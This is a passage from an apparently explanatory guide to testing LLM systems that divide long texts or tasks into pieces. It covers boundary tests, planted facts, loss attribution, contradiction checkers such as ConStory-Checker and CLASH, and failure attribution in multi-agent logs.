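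A good baseline is the model's performance on tasks it usually gets right in one go. The pieces should be small enough that even these tasks have several boundaries, and the results should be compared task by task. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both versions get 70 right and 12 wrong, only the uncut version gets another 14 right, and only the divided version gets the last 4 right. The scores, 84 and 74, differ by 10, but 14 tasks may have failed because of the cuts and should be examined. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because if cutting had no effect, the 18 tasks on which the versions disagree would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

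Xu and colleagues make a similar comparison across several piece sizes to roughly measure how much the parts of a task depend on one another. Good results on small tasks don't guarantee good results on large ones, which have more boundaries and longer distances between related facts.

A model's answers can vary between identical runs, so the test should start with two runs that use the original boundaries. Suppose 6 of 100 answers change between those runs, and 21 change when every boundary moves by half a piece. The extra 15 suggest that the answers are sensitive to the cut, as Wu and colleagues' book summaries were. The pieces should stay the same length, because a change in length could also explain the difference. Moving by half a piece works well because it puts each old boundary in the middle of a new piece.

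This test doesn't show which of two different answers is right, and an answer that never changes can still be wrong. For example, the ladder in chapter 2 and the window in chapter 20 will be in different pieces wherever the boundaries fall, unless the pieces are very large.

Planted facts give more control. For example, a tester could add "The spare key to the boathouse hangs in Mr Odum's office" in one place and "Mr Odum's office is on the third floor" in another, then ask which floor the key is on. These are invented results for a system with pieces of 4,000 tokens:

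| Distance between the facts | Same piece | Opposite sides of a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 96% | 70% |
| 1,500 | 93% | 68% |
| 3,000 | 88% | 62% |

At equal distances, the boundary lowers accuracy by about 26 points. Comparing the closest pairs in the same piece with the most distant pairs on opposite sides would show a 34-point drop, but 8 of those points come from distance. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), however, found that most models detected contradictions equally well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart.

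The fairest comparison keeps the text the same and moves only the boundary, so that the same two facts are in one piece in one run and in different pieces in the next. It also helps to ask about each fact separately, to check whether the workers can find it. Removing one fact from some texts shows how often the system guesses the floor. If the facts are too far apart to fit in one piece, the comparison has to be with the uncut baseline.

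Other differences between test cases can easily be mistaken for the effect of a boundary. Sami and colleagues planted contradictions in the local government's policies, and their models confirmed 82% to 94% of those within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. However, they had also reworded the clauses they moved to another document, so that the two sides of a contradiction didn't share the same words, and this may account for part of the gap.

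### Finding the largest loss

The fourth test needs correct notes for every piece, usually written by people. It provides the numbers for Xu and colleagues' three factors. Suppose the scores are:

| Version | Score | Ratio to the score above | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answer | 1.00 | – | – |
| Best available merge of correct notes | 0.90 | 0.90 | The cut |
| System's own merge of correct notes | 0.72 | 0.80 | The merge |
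| Full system | 0.36 | 0.50 | The workers |

The workers cause the largest loss. If they made no mistakes, the score would double from 0.36 to 0.72. Removing only the merge loss would raise it to 0.45, and removing only the cut loss would raise it to 0.40, provided the other ratios stayed the same. So although this system does lose something at its boundaries, they are a poor place to start improving it.

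The 0.90 is an estimate, because nobody can try every possible merge. It is the best score that a strong model, a person or a program reached with the correct notes. If someone later found a merge that scored 0.96, the cut's ratio would rise to 0.96 and the merge's ratio would fall to 0.75. The workers' ratio would stay at 0.50, because it compares two runs of the system's own merge. Xu and colleagues note that the three losses can't be observed directly from ordinary task scores.

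The people who write the correct notes should see only what the workers saw. Someone who has read the whole chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* might write that the man asks for a dance. The merge would then produce the right answer, and the measurements would not show the loss caused by the cut.

The notes should also follow the workers' report format. If even the best merge scores badly, the format may be leaving out something the pieces contain, as when each worker reports only its second-smallest number. Repeating the merge with notes that include more shows whether the format is the cause. A low ratio for the workers calls for a second test with shorter pieces. If their notes improve, the original pieces were probably too long for them to read accurately.

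### Searching a finished text for contradictions

A long story has no single correct version to compare it with, so testers look for places where it contradicts itself. ConStory-Checker, the program that Li and colleagues used to count errors in *Lost in Stories*, does this in four steps:

1. It extracts claims that might conflict with others, using separate instructions for each of its five categories of error.
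2. It pairs the claims.
3. It judges whether each pair is consistent or contradictory.
4. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict.

In one story, a box of donated books is labeled 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother donating them in the late 1970s, when the character was in middle school. Quoting both passages lets a person confirm the contradiction without rereading the story.

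To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55.0% of them, and 88.4% of the errors it reported were planted. It was weakest on narrative and style, where it found 35% of the errors, compared with 60.5% for characterisation and 62.5% for factual details. Two professional web novelists found 17.1% of the errors according to the paper's text, or an average of 13.9% according to its table. They received $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days, so a careful editor might do much better.

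If the checker performed equally well on ordinary stories, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the number it reports. But planted errors can't show whether it does. A model that has to insert an error may choose an obvious one, such as a change of eye colour, which another model may find more easily than errors that arise by accident. Planted errors also can't show how often each kind occurs naturally. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations in which 87% of the conflicts were artificial.

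Planted contradictions also represent only some boundary failures. If a summary never mentions the ladder, there is no second passage to quote. ConStory-Checker also doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as a character's lie or a final twist that overturns what the reader believed.

A checker that reads in pieces can miss the same contradictions as the system it is checking. If both use the same boundaries and compare claims only within a piece, neither will compare the two birth dates in chapters 14 and 39 of the horror story about the videotape. Moving the checker's boundaries by half a piece would bring together split claims up to half a piece apart, but none more than a whole piece apart. Extracting claims first and comparing them across the whole text avoids this limit, provided the extraction keeps both claims. A checker that extracts only suspicious sentences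 may discard "She was born in 1961" because it looks harmless without the other date.

### Comparing millions of pairs

Comparing every pair of claims soon takes a lot of compute, so the *CLASH* system first narrows the search. For each clause, a model writes a sentence of context, much as in contextual retrieval, and an imaginary clause that would contradict it. The system uses both to search for real clauses that might conflict. For the local government's policies, this reduced 1.54 million pairs to about 31,000. A small model then reduced those to 490, which still included 92 of the 100 planted contradictions.

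In the last step, a model judges each remaining pair. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 found 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the five clauses on either side of each, it found 76 and raised 5. Two clauses often seem to contradict each other only because the exception that explains the difference is in the next sentence, so a checker needs carried context as much as a worker does. The false-alarm counts are somewhat favorable to the model because they leave out most unexpected pairs that involve a planted clause.

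Giving a model a whole document and asking for all its contradictions worked much worse. The two models tested this way found more than 90% of the planted contradictions within a document, but at least 86% of the contradictions they reported were wrong. Reading everything at once therefore doesn't remove the need to compare specific pairs.

Sami and colleagues also ran their system on unaltered documents. They confirmed five real contradictions by hand, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies. These are better evidence that the method is useful than planted errors are, but they don't show how many real contradictions it missed.

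A checker that detects a contradiction in a document is also less useful if it can't identify the sentences involved. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the quoted evidence separately in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. A checker that quotes the whole document will always include the right sentences, so they also measured how much of the quoted text was relevant.

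One method for finding contradictions in a document prompts a model to list the inconsistent sentences, removes them, and repeats until the model finds no more. A final model call then discards weak evidence. The method improved the quoted evidence but gave no clear advantage in deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. Removing a sentence hides any other contradiction that involves it. The test documents averaged fewer than 40 sentences, so the results may not carry over to a book.

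### Tracing an agent's failure to a step

A failed run by a team of agents can leave a log of a hundred steps, and the failure may become visible long after the step that caused it. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

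Models found the task much harder. Of three methods, giving GPT-4o the whole log worked best for finding the responsible agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step. As with other long texts, a model needs the whole log to understand who caused a failure, but the length makes it hard to pick out one line.

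The results were more useful when Zhang and colleagues combined them across all the failures of one system. Every method then correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve, even without trusting the explanation of any single failure.

Part of the difficulty is that these logs record what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the 184 failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and the messages it saw. Their results with one method were:

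| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Complete records and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The inputs matter especially for boundary failures. The charging agent's output would be the same whether it never received the date format, which is a boundary failure, or received the format and ignored it, which is the agent's own failure. Only a record of its input can show which happened.

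Newer methods try to separate the source of an error from its consequences. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts at the final failure and works back through the steps whose information contributed to it. The system also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It then selects up to four candidate steps, and a model judges whether correcting each would have saved the run. On Zhang and colleagues' failure logs, it found the right step in 50.0% of 126 short logs from automatically generated teams, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. On 58 mostly longer logs from a hand-designed system, it found the right step in 32.8%, compared with 29.3%, a difference of only two logs. The system never reruns the task, so its judgement about what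 a correction would do could be wrong.

Researchers also disagree about which step to blame for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent misses it. Correcting either step could make the run succeed. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first step because it is earlier. Chen and colleagues would blame the second because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error.

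Some boundary failures can't be traced to one responsible step. In the billing program, changing either agent's date format would fix the result, and neither agent did anything wrong given what it knew. The earliest-error rule would single out whichever agent wrote its code first. *ASCon* (2026) defines the task more broadly, allowing several faulty agents and steps in one run, each with its own types of failure. Even under that definition, the useful finding is that nobody specified the date format. A tester can confirm this by adding the format to both agents' instructions and rerunning the work from that point. A single success could be luck, so the tester should also repeat the run several times without the added instruction.

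### From symptom to cause

These are the most common signs of trouble in a divided task, with a test for each suspected cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The uncut baseline fails too | The task is too hard for the model, or the text is too long | Try a shorter version of the same task |
| Answers change more when boundaries move than between identical runs | Some boundaries separate related facts that are close together | Plant pairs of facts at equal distances, with and without a boundary between them |
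| The uncut version is right, but the divided one is wrong wherever the boundaries fall | The related facts are further apart than one piece | Add the missing fact to the worker's context and rerun |
| No available merge gets the right answer from correct notes | The cut or the report format leaves out something essential | Allow fuller notes, then try larger pieces |
| A person or stronger model gets the right answer from correct notes, but the system doesn't | The merge step | Replace only the merge step |
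| The score rises sharply when correct notes replace the workers' notes | Worker errors | Compare the two sets of notes, then try shorter pieces |
| The result counts some items twice | Overlap | Rerun without overlap, or have workers report each item's position |
| Each part passes its own tests, but the joined program fails | The agents made different assumptions about what passes between them | Specify the format or meaning in both agents' instructions and rerun |
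| An agent repeats finished work or breaks an earlier rule | The handoff left out a result or an instruction | Restore the missing line and rerun from the handoff |
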